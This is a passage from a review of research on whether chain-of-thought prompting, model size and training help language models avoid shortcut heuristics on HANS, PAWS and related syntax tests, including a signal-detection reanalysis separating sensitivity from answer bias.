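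This experiment is stronger than many others in one respect, because its direct prompt probably kept the model from writing out its reasoning. A comparison of direct answers with reasoning means little if the model reasons in both conditions, as models often do. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. They also asked 29 models for only the final answers to grade-school math problems, and 43.7% of the replies ran past a few words. When the prompt included five examples with bare answers, the share dropped to 4.0%. The eight bare-label examples in the HANS experiment probably had a similar effect, which a zero-shot direct prompt would not have, although sentence pairs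 are not math problems.

The weakest point is the prompt. The margins above account only for the choice of test items, but a different set of eight examples or a different way of describing the sentences might also have changed the scores. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned prompts might do better. Still, in their tests one kind of written analysis failed to remove the heuristics and often seemed to strengthen them, which refutes the claim that any written reasoning will help.

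### Forming questions and changing tense

In Mueller and colleagues' main experiments, the model has to write a whole sentence, so a preference for one label cannot affect the score. In each of the two tasks, the solved examples fit both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. The test included familiar items, for which the two rules give the same answer, and items for which they give different answers.

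The first task is to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. English does this by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. In a statement such as "The newt has amused the yaks that haven't slept", that is also the first auxiliary in the sentence, so a model could get the question right by always moving the first one. It could not do so with this statement from the paper:

> The salamanders near my yaks that haven't entertained your unicorn have amused the newt.

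The first auxiliary is "haven't", but it belongs to a clause inside the subject. The correct question begins "Have the salamanders".

The second task is to change a sentence from past to present tense. "Your peacocks that admired the raven remembered your vulture" should become "Your peacocks that admire the raven remember your vulture." The past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the model has to identify each verb's subject. A model that matches each verb to the nearest noun before it would write "remembers", to agree with "raven".

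In these experiments, reasoning often raised accuracy on familiar items but not on items that separate structure from word order. This counts against the view that reasoning removes shortcuts, though a researcher who looked only at familiar items would have seen an improvement. The models seem to have become better at carrying out the task while still using a rule that fails on harder sentences.

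Most of the tense errors came from matching a verb to a recent noun. The errors on questions were more surprising because the models used a negation cue that the researchers' two candidate rules did not include. They typically moved whichever auxiliary was not negated, wherever it stood. This works for "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak", where "has" is the right word to move, but it produces the wrong question when the main clause contains "hasn't" and the inner clause contains "has".

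Reasoning helped some models considerably. With eight worked examples that set out the reasoning as code, GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 both reached about 97%. Mueller and colleagues link this kind of success to training on code more than to model size. The HANS experiment tested only verbal reasoning, so it doesn't show whether code would have helped there.

A model could also fail these tasks for reasons other than a preference for simple rules. It might lack the grammar, or it might be poor at learning any task from a few examples. The familiar items partly control for the second possibility, since a model that gets them right has at least understood the task. Much smaller language models get close to 100% on the harder items after full training on the task. Language models can therefore evidently learn the necessary grammar, but eight examples and some written reasoning often fail to get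 a model to use it.

### How writing could make things worse

Later experiments suggest that reasoning might harm a model that is learning from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models nine sets of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns each input into an output. Direct answers were more accurate than answers with reasoning by an average of 5.1 points, and the relative gap was smaller on text than on symbols.

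One cause was the distance that reasoning text puts between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. Moving the model's reasoning before the examples recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The other cause was that models were worse at stating the hidden rule than at applying it after being told it. On one dataset, they stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases but got 16.7% of the answers right with reasoning, so many correct answers must have followed a wrong explanation.

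Distance does not convincingly explain the HANS results. It could make a model less accurate, but it would not explain why the errors lean toward "entailment". A faulty written analysis would explain this if the model mainly lists the ways in which the sentences match. The puzzles and the HANS experiment are only roughly comparable, however, because only the HANS experiment included worked reasoning in its examples.

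Describing the structure of sentences can also push a model in the other direction, toward answering "non-entailment". In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o a diagram, produced by a separate program, of who did what to whom in each sentence. With no solved examples in the prompt, the diagrams raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87%. Min and colleagues attribute the gain not to a better grasp of meaning but to the diagrams exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "non-entailment" more often. The same kind of diagram lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%.

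## The view that scale and training explain the gains

On this view, most of the improvement since BERT came from more parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), more training text, and better choices about what that text contains and what further training follows. A model that has learned enough grammar would not need to write out its reasoning before judging a short passive sentence. Written reasoning would then help little, or help only models that are already good.

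Fewer than one in a thousand MNLI training pairs go against the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that learns only the common patterns will keep it. One reason to expect size to help is that a larger model may also learn from the rare exceptions and drop the heuristic.

### BERT's generation at two sizes

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap third of HANS. They trained each model six times, with different random seeds and learning rates, and reported the median. The large versions have about 350 million parameters, roughly three times as many as the base versions. Arrows in the table point from one pass through the training data to six.

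| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary MNLI | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50 → 53 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59 → 75 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 55 → 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 91 → 96 |

Larger versions and versions with more training did better, but ordinary MNLI scores hardly reflect this. Between the first and sixth training passes, RoBERTa-base gained about 1 point on MNLI and 67 points on the non-entailment items.

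Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap in accuracy between the two halves of the test. For BERT-base, longer training cut that gap from 93.7 points to 18.5 but raised balanced accuracy only from 50% to 53%, so it had mostly stopped favoring "entailment" without getting much better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. The other three models did get better at distinguishing them.

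Factors other than size also mattered. After six passes, RoBERTa-base beat BERT-large by 12 points with about a third of the parameters. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer on more text.

To find out why the large versions do better, Bandel and colleagues tested the models before any NLI training. They ranked 3,000 new sentences by the probability that a group of language models assigned them, then measured how well each version predicted the words. The large versions had 4% to 8% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower perplexity on improbable ones. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from rare cases, but two pairs of models are too few to establish it.

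The same experiment on other tasks gave mixed results. For PAWS, the best model was the large version of ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. After six passes through a set of ordinary question pairs, it recognized 94% of the paraphrases but only 42% of the non-paraphrases, while the base version recognized 35% of the non-paraphrases. RoBERTa-large got only 24% of the non-paraphrases right, 2 points more than RoBERTa-base. Bandel and colleagues also built ALSQA, a set of 365 questions that each share many words with an accompanying passage. About half of the questions can't be answered from the passage. ELECTRA-large correctly rejected 72% of these unanswerable questions and ELECTRA-base 55%. Five further passes added only about 1 point to either score.

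Bandel and colleagues regard the lexical overlap part of HANS as practically solved by RoBERTa-large. The other two parts, subsequence and constituent, were not solved. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS non-entailment items in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* If it handled lexical overlap there about as well as in Bandel and colleagues' tests, it must have averaged around 40% on the non-entailment items in the other two parts.

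### From 1.5 billion parameters to 530 billion

Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was among the largest language models of its time. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) analyzes its performance on HANS in unusual detail. The researchers asked the model for "True" or "False" directly and gave it solved examples from the HANS training set, excluding any built from the same template as the test item.

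GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than chance, however many examples the prompt contained. Megatron-Turing reached 70.2% with two examples, and 78.6% with more examples and a cut-off between the two answers adjusted to offset the model's bias toward one of them. The two models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers also tested earlier checkpoints of Megatron-Turing, which are all the same size, and found that accuracy rose with the amount of training text.

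They published the accuracy for each of the 30 templates, measured with 32 solved examples and adjusted cut-offs. The accuracies below are averaged by heuristic.

| Megatron-Turing's accuracy (%) | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64 | 98 | 81 |
| Subsequence | 84 | 61 | 72 |
| Constituent | 76 | 70 | 73 |

Megatron-Turing's non-entailment scores are far above BERT's in 2019, and it reached them without written reasoning. In the first row, however, it got nearly all the lexical overlap non-entailment items right but missed over a third of the entailment items. It accepted only 46% of pairs like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", which people find trivial. The researchers' explanation is that the model predicts "entailment" more readily when the hypothesis appears word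 for word in the premise than when the two only share words. Part of its success on lexical overlap may therefore come from a stricter surface rule.

The model did worst on the template for sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary". It got 26% of these right. The researchers note that such sentences also briefly mislead human readers. They conclude that the model can apply many grammatical rules but still relies on the heuristics by default.

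### Llama 3.1 and Mistral

The most direct evidence for an effect of size comes from *Lost in Inference*, in which Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models of different sizes. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers offered lettered answers and took the letter each model gave the highest probability, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

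All six models did poorly on HANS with no solved examples. One example helped a lot, and the benefit leveled off at around ten. With examples, larger models in both families did clearly better than smaller ones. Meta trained the three Llama models on the same amount of text, so the quantity of training data is unlikely to explain the differences among them.

The researchers also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens. The smaller one, given four solved examples in the prompt, never rose above chance on HANS, SNLI or MNLI during training. The released Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained for much longer, did better. Small models can therefore improve on these tests, but they may need far more text.

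These gains would mean little if the models had seen the test items in training. To check, Madaan and colleagues measured the share of each item's tokens that fell within eight-token sequences also found in the training text. They then compared the score on the full test with the score on items that had little or no overlap. For HANS, they found almost no overlapping items and no sign of inflated scores.

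This check used the training text of the two new models, not that of Llama 3.1, so the released models could still have been trained on HANS. It also looked for copied wording in matches of eight tokens, which would miss the same sentence frame filled with different nouns. A model can benefit from HANS-like pairs without training on the actual ones, as BERT did in 2019. Mueller and colleagues mention a reply from Google's Bard that its training data included datasets such as HANS, but a chatbot's account of its own training data is poor evidence.

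### Where size made little difference

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, compared BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 line with an estimated 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa-large. The smaller models learned from full training sets, while code-davinci-002 got 16 solved examples in its prompt. These examples came from MNLI for the HANS test and from Quora question pairs for the PAWS test.

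| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

On HANS, code-davinci-002 did slightly worse than RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model. It got 97% of the lexical overlap non-entailment items right, but only 54% of the subsequence ones and 42% of the constituent ones. Si and colleagues emphasize that it scored only 2 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, compared with 12 for RoBERTa-large, but that gap is small mainly because its MNLI score is low.

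Plain accuracy exaggerates the lead of the larger model, code-davinci-002, on PAWS. The scores that Bandel and colleagues report for ELECTRA-large imply that only about 28% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases. If Si and colleagues used the same mix, a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, close to code-davinci-002's 73.7% in the table. Code-davinci-002 was probably doing more than repeating one answer, since it scored 80.5% on PAWS with four examples and did well on ordinary question pairs.

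Si and colleagues also tested two earlier OpenAI models on PAWS. Text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 32.1%, and text-davinci-001, with 175 billion, scored 42.4%, a gain of 10 points with a 26-fold increase in size. Code-davinci-002, which is roughly the same size as text-davinci-001 but was trained on more text and a great deal of computer code, scored 31 points higher than text-davinci-001.

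Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in their question and tense tasks, where models of about the same size differed widely. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, formed questions much more accurately than Llama 2 with 70 billion. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to code, which made up an estimated 20% of CodeLlama's training data and 4% of Llama 2's. Code has many nested structures and values that a reader must track over many lines, so training on it may teach a model to look for similar structure in sentences.

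Mueller and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, has the opposite effect. Text-davinci-003, which had this training, did well on familiar items but worse than comparable models on items that separate structure from word order. Perhaps the training rewards qualities that people notice at the expense of grammatical detail. They call the finding preliminary because they compared finished commercial models that may differ in other ways.

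Neither effect holds consistently on HANS. The table shows balanced accuracy under direct prompting, calculated from Mueller and colleagues' scores. Differences under about 5 points could be due to the choice of items.

| Model | Parameters (partly estimated) | Training | HANS balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | Human-written demonstrations | 70.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 175 billion | About 20% code | 86.5 |
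| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | code-davinci-002 plus demonstrations | 81.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | Similar, plus human feedback | 83.7 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | About 5% code | 79.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | PaLM plus instructions | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | About 4% code | 80.8 |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | Llama 2's data plus code, then instructions | 78.8 |

PaLM is 16 times the size of CodeLlama and scored the same. Flan-PaLM is the same size as PaLM and scored 10 points lower, so a relatively short period of further training mattered more than a large difference in size. CodeLlama's extra code gave it no advantage over Llama 2, and Mueller and colleagues found no significant benefit from code on HANS in general. Human feedback did not obviously hurt performance. Text-davinci-003 got fewer non-entailment items right than text-davinci-002 but more entailment items,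 and its balanced accuracy was slightly higher.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* reports that larger Llama 2 Chat models depend more on shortcuts under direct prompting, which counts against scale as an explanation for the gains. With three solved MNLI examples, average accuracy on non-entailment items fell from 56% at 7 billion parameters to 24% at 13 billion and 3% at 70 billion. With no examples, however, the 70-billion model did best and the 13-billion model did worst.

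Balanced accuracy changes the picture, because accuracy on entailment items rose as the other scores fell.

| Llama 2 Chat, balanced accuracy on HANS (%) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 53.7 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Direct, three examples | 57.3 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 53.3 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Reasoning, three examples | 54.6 | 53.0 | 64.0 |

Under direct prompting, all three sizes stayed close to chance. The largest model was much more biased toward "entailment" when the prompt contained examples, but the smaller ones had little ability to lose. The same paper's PAWS scores, with direct prompting and no examples, also varied little, at 49.5%, 50.0% and 52.0%.

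The source of the solved examples may explain much of the disagreement about the effect of model size. The Megatron-Turing prompts contained pairs from HANS, and Madaan and colleagues also drew examples from the datasets they tested on. Si, Mueller, Yuan and their colleagues used MNLI pairs or no examples. Larger models may be better at using examples that go against the heuristics, but ordinary MNLI pairs don't give them that help.

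### Separating size from reasoning

When a small model that answers directly is compared with a large one that reasons, the difference in scores could come from size, reasoning or both. Separating the two effects requires testing both models both ways, as Yuan and colleagues did with Llama 3 Instruct at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with no solved examples in the prompt. The scores below are averages across the three heuristics.

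| Llama 3, balanced accuracy on HANS (%) | Direct | Reasoning | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 71.5 | 69.4 | −2.2 |
| 70B | 71.0 | 75.1 | +4.1 |
| **Change with size** | −0.6 | +5.7 | |

Scores improved only when the larger model was prompted to reason. Llama 2 Chat shows a similar pattern. Depending on whether the prompt included examples, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters changed its score by +2 or −6 points with direct prompting, and by +6 or +9 points with reasoning.

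One explanation is that a small model's written analysis contains too many mistakes to be useful, while a large model has learned more grammar than its direct answers show. But the averages combine heuristics with very different results, and this explanation fits only one heuristic well.

| Llama 3, balanced accuracy (%) | 8B direct | 70B direct | 8B reasoning | 70B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
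| Lexical overlap | 86.8 | 95.6 | 79.8 | 89.2 |
| Subsequence | 68.3 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 76.1 |
| Constituent | 59.6 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 60.1 |

On lexical overlap items, the larger model scored about 9 points higher with either prompt, and reasoning lowered both models' scores by about 7 points. The third view predicts this pattern. On constituent items, the larger model did worse with either prompt, and reasoning helped both models. Subsequence items were the only ones where reasoning hurt the small model and helped the large one, and this difference accounts for most of the combined effect in the averages. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the larger model scored 12 to 14 points higher, and reasoning added 3 to 5 points.

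Using one model family removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models such as PaLM and CodeLlama. Balanced accuracy also addresses one problem in Shortcut Suite's scoring, because a model that picks at random among three labels still averages 50% across the two halves of HANS. The table is therefore good evidence that neither size nor reasoning reliably improves HANS scores by itself.

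The comparison cannot show how large the combined effect is in general. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each is represented by a single trained model. Nobody has retrained Llama 3 to see whether its HANS scores vary by chance as much as BERT's did for McCoy and colleagues. HANS also has only 30 templates, each contributing 3.3 points to the average, so passing two more would be enough to produce any of the changes in the first Llama 3 table. Because both models come from the same family and had similar training, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effects of training.

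### Newer models

There seems to be no published test of HANS or PAWS across several sizes of a single 2025 or 2026 model family under direct prompting, but scores for individual models suggest that size still matters for small models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, scored 52.3% on HANS with the prompt and examples from *Lost in Inference*. GPT-2, which is similar in size, also stayed near chance, so six years of better training had not solved HANS for models this small. The researchers then amplified the attention heads that help the model connect separated parts of a sentence, such as "athlete" and "saw" in "the athlete who the judges saw". Accuracy rose to 54.9%, which suggests that the model had some relevant grammatical knowledge that it was not fully using.

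Larger models do much better, though not in strict order of size. In Honda and Oka's tests with label-only examples, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did worse on HANS than GPT-4o but better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training also matters. Models that Min and colleagues fine-tuned for the task answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, which limits balanced accuracy to about 55%. Fine-tuning on ordinary NLI data can evidently still produce the behavior that McCoy and colleagues found in 2019.

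A recent test in Japanese gives less support to size as an explanation. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) covers sentences with particles that work like English "only" or "even". With no solved examples, the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 had accuracy comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though its Japanese training may have made up for its size. Every model had trouble with pairs of sentences that were similar in meaning when the first did not entail the second. HANS tests for a similar failure, but its cue is shared words rather than similar meaning.

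Higher-scoring models also don't always handle changes in wording better. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words with synonyms in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 58%, 63% and 80% on the original questions, and the new wording changed their scores by 7, 8 and 9 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote the new versions, so errors in the rewriting could account for part of the change.

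Two studies of other tasks offer evidence on how model size and reasoning interact. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text beat a larger one under direct prompting. With chain-of-thought prompting, the smaller model's median lead disappeared, and the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. But the researchers had picked these cases because the larger model did badly, so some recovery would be likely on any second test. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on tasks where larger models do worse, performance declined little when models reasoned for longer. Adding parameters and adding reasoning therefore seem to cause different kinds of failure, so the effect of one is a poor guide to the effect of the other.

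## Whether the gains are better inference or a changed answer preference

Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on constituent non-entailment items in Shortcut Suite by 41 points. But its accuracy on entailment items fell by 42 points, from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the model had simply become less likely to answer "entailment".

Most results are harder to interpret, because a model's ability and its answer preference often change together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, memory and reasoning, has separate measures for the two.

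### Sensitivity and criterion

The method starts from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often the model says "entailment" when the premise does entail the hypothesis. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it says "entailment" when the premise does not, which is 100% minus its accuracy on non-entailment items. Two formulas combine them:

sensitivity *d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

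The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The same increase in percentage points changes z more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

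*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains that the theory assumes each item provides some evidence for a "yes", and that a person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For HANS, the entailment items would form one bell curve of evidence and the non-entailment items another. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, which is zero for a model that says "entailment" equally often on both kinds of item. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* indicates a bias toward "entailment", and a positive *c* indicates a bias toward "non-entailment".

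This analysis does not require a language model to contain such a threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses signal detection theory to break down performance, not to describe how models work. Sensitivity and criterion do seem to behave differently in practice. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured both in 44 open models that had to decide whether to take an action. Larger models in a family had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine the criterion.

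### Three cases from Shortcut Suite

The table applies the formulas to three of Yuan and colleagues' results. Arrows point from direct prompting to reasoning, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | *d'* | *c* | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, constituent | 95.9 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 58.3 | −0.67 → −0.11 | −2.07 → −0.15 | 48.4 → 47.8 |
| GPT-4, constituent | 96.7 → 96.0 | 20.0 → 6.0 | 2.68 → 3.31 | −0.50 → −0.10 | 88.4 → 95.0 |
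| GPT-4, subsequence | 95.8 → 98.0 | 26.5 → 38.7 | 2.36 → 2.34 | −0.55 → −0.88 | 84.7 → 79.7 |

Llama 2 13B could not tell the two kinds of constituent item apart with either prompt. Its sensitivity was at or below zero both times, and the large change was in its criterion. The rise in sensitivity from −0.67 to −0.11 is not much of an improvement, because the −0.67 comes from a difference of only three points between *H* and *F*, which the z-transform magnifies when both rates are close to 100%.

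By contrast, GPT-4's sensitivity on constituent items rose, because it made far fewer false alarms and almost as many hits. Its criterion also moved closer to the midpoint, which alone would have raised balanced accuracy to about 91%. Better discrimination therefore accounts for roughly four of the seven points gained.

On subsequence items, GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell by 12 points on non-entailment items and rose by only 2 on entailment items. Balanced accuracy fell by 5 points, but sensitivity hardly changed, which suggests a stronger bias toward "entailment" rather than a loss of ability. GPT-4 already favored that answer under direct prompting, so favoring it more could add few hits but many false alarms.

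Balanced accuracy completely removes the effect of answer preference only for a model that cannot tell the items apart. For a better model, the score also depends on its threshold for choosing an answer. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people, whose ability to tell valid from invalid arguments seemed to vary with how believable the conclusion was. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study's argument that this difference may come from analyzing accuracy on a linear scale, which balanced accuracy also uses.

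### Both studies, scored on both labels

Balanced accuracy is still a much better summary than non-entailment accuracy alone. The next table shows it for the eight main models in Shortcut Suite, averaged over the three heuristics, and the changes on each half of the test.

| Shortcut Suite, no solved examples | Entailment items (points) | Non-entailment items (points) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
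| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +8 | −3 | 63.0 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | +1 | 90.5 → 90.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | −13 | +5 | 73.6 → 69.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | −4 | +3 | 53.7 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | −43 | +41 | 57.3 → 56.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +3 | +3 | 56.0 → 59.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | +1 | +1 | 53.2 → 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +24 | −10 | 67.8 → 74.7 |

Reasoning raised balanced accuracy in four of the eight models, left GPT-4's at about 90.5%, and lowered it in the other three. Only Gemini-Pro's fell by more than a point. On average, the models gained 5 points on non-entailment items and lost 3 on entailment items, for a net gain of 1 point in balanced accuracy.

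With three solved examples in the prompt, balanced accuracy rose in only three of the eight. The average gain of 7.5 points on non-entailment items came with a loss of 7.0 on entailment items.

Mistral-7B's losses on non-entailment items are less puzzling given that its balanced accuracy rose more than any other model's. Under direct prompting, it answered "neutral" far too often, even on ordinary MNLI pairs. Reasoning made it answer "entailment" more often, and most of the additional "entailment" answers on HANS were correct.

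The same calculation for the ten models that Mueller and colleagues tested gives a more negative picture.

| Mueller and colleagues, eight solved examples | Entailment items (points) | Non-entailment items (points) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | +41 | −80 | 70.0 → 50.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | +5 | −22 | 86.5 → 78.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | +26 | −34 | 81.2 → 77.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 | −22 | 83.7 → 73.8 |
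| gpt-3.5-turbo | −74 | −30 | 60.7 → 8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | −6 | 80.5 → 77.5 |
| PaLM | +2 | −6 | 79.0 → 77.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 0 | +7 | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| Llama 2 | +4 | −17 | 80.8 → 74.3 |
| CodeLlama | −21 | +10 | 78.8 → 73.3 |

Only Flan-PaLM improved. The figures for gpt-3.5-turbo probably reflect answers that the scoring could not recognize, so the comparisons below leave it out.

Much of the apparent harm was still a change in answer preference. The clearest example is text-davinci-002 on lexical overlap items. With reasoning, it went from leaning slightly against answering "entailment" to leaning slightly toward it. Its accuracy rose from 84% to 98% on entailment items and fell from 98% to 84% on non-entailment items, while its balanced accuracy stayed at 91% and its sensitivity did not change.

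Scoring entailment items as well as non-entailment items removes most of the disagreement between the two studies. On non-entailment items alone, reasoning produced an average gain of 5 points in Shortcut Suite and an average loss of 19 in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, a difference of 24 points. In balanced accuracy, the averages are a gain of 1 and a loss of 6, a difference of 7. Much of both losses in Mueller and colleagues' experiment comes from a sharp drop by text-davinci-001, and without that model they shrink to 11 and 4 points. For GPT-4, the studies no longer conflict overall, since its score did not change in one and fell by 3 points in the other, with a margin of about 4 points for the choice of items.

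The studies still disagree on the constituent items. In Shortcut Suite, reasoning raised balanced accuracy on these items in six of the eight models, although two of the six only went from below chance to about chance. In the other experiment, reasoning lowered it in every model. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 88% to 95% in the first study and fell from 74% to 67% in the second.

A change in preference cannot explain all of the losses on constituent items. Code-davinci-002 got 96% of the entailment items right with either prompt, but its accuracy on non-entailment items fell from 74% to 35%, and its sensitivity fell from about 2.3 to 1.3. Text-davinci-002 gained 31 points on entailment items and lost 50 on non-entailment items, but its sensitivity fell only from about 1.5 to 1.3. Sensitivity on constituent items fell in all nine models, while sensitivity on lexical overlap items rose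 in six of them.

So when entailment items are included, Shortcut Suite gives little support to the claim that reasoning reduces shortcut use in general. The claim that reasoning strengthens the heuristics holds mainly for one of the three. The remaining conflict probably comes from differences between the experiments, including the solved examples and the instructions for what the model should write.

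### ChatGPT on embedded premises

A third study found that models' answer preference reversed while their ability barely changed. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested inferences that people find trivial, such as inferring "Something hit a light post" from "A balloon hit a light post". They then put the premise inside a longer sentence. The hypothesis still follows from "She realized that a balloon hit a light post", because people can only realize things that are true, but it does not follow from "I suspect a balloon hit a light post".

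A model that distinguishes the two verbs should answer "entailment" after "realized" and "neutral" after "suspect". The share of "entailment" answers is therefore the hit rate for "realized" premises and the false-alarm rate for "suspect" premises. The table shows how often ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo) answered "entailment" for two kinds of inference.

| "Entailment" answers (%) | Direct | Reasoning |
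|---|---|---|
| From a specific noun to "someone" or "something", entailed | 72 | 8 |
| Same inference, not entailed | 57 | 1 |
| From a narrow description to a broader one ("blue and purple pansies" to "pansies"), entailed | 56 | 26 |
| Same inference, not entailed | 60 | 21 |

Under direct prompting, ChatGPT leaned toward "entailment" whether or not the longer sentence preserved the inference. With reasoning, it leaned against "entailment" in both cases. This almost eliminated the errors in the second row but increased those in the first. Balanced accuracy fell from 58% to 54% for the first kind of inference and rose from 48% to 53% for the second, staying close to chance throughout.

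Basmov and colleagues doubt that word overlap caused ChatGPT's original tendency to answer "entailment". The short premises overlap more with their hypotheses than the longer ones do, yet ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often for the longer ones. An answer preference can evidently arise without the shortcuts that HANS tests.

The researchers also read 55 of ChatGPT's explanations. A correct label followed a correct explanation in 13 cases and a wrong explanation in another 13. The explanations sometimes mentioned the phrase around the premise, such as "I suspect", but never based the label on it. One common mistake explains much of the shift away from "entailment". ChatGPT treated "someone" as a particular other person, so it labelled "Mary lent him money" as not entailing "Someone lent him money".

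A model's answer preference can also change between versions even when the prompt stays the same. On the inferences to a broader description, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "entailment" for 39% of the entailed items and 16% of the non-entailed items. The June version did so for 71% and 44%. Sensitivity was about 0.7 for both versions, so only the criterion changed.

Written reasoning can strongly affect answer preference in later models too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how far an option's position influenced four small models making economic choices. Asking the models to explain before choosing increased the influence in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B.

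A shift in answer preference can raise accuracy. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o meaning diagrams, it gave a net 1,759 more non-entailment answers on HANS, and accuracy rose by 5 points. If the test covered all 30,000 HANS items, roughly 1,600 of the additional answers were right and about 100 were wrong. A model that can already distinguish the items but says "entailment" too readily could gain this much from a higher threshold for that answer alone. On MNLI, the diagrams added 2,274 non-entailment answers, and accuracy fell by 16 points.

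### Limits of the method

The formulas assume a choice between two answers. Mueller and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, but Shortcut Suite's reasoning prompt has three labels, so random answers give a *c* of 0.43. If the direct prompt offered only two labels, the extra one could explain part of the shift in *c*. Sensitivity would still be zero for random answers.

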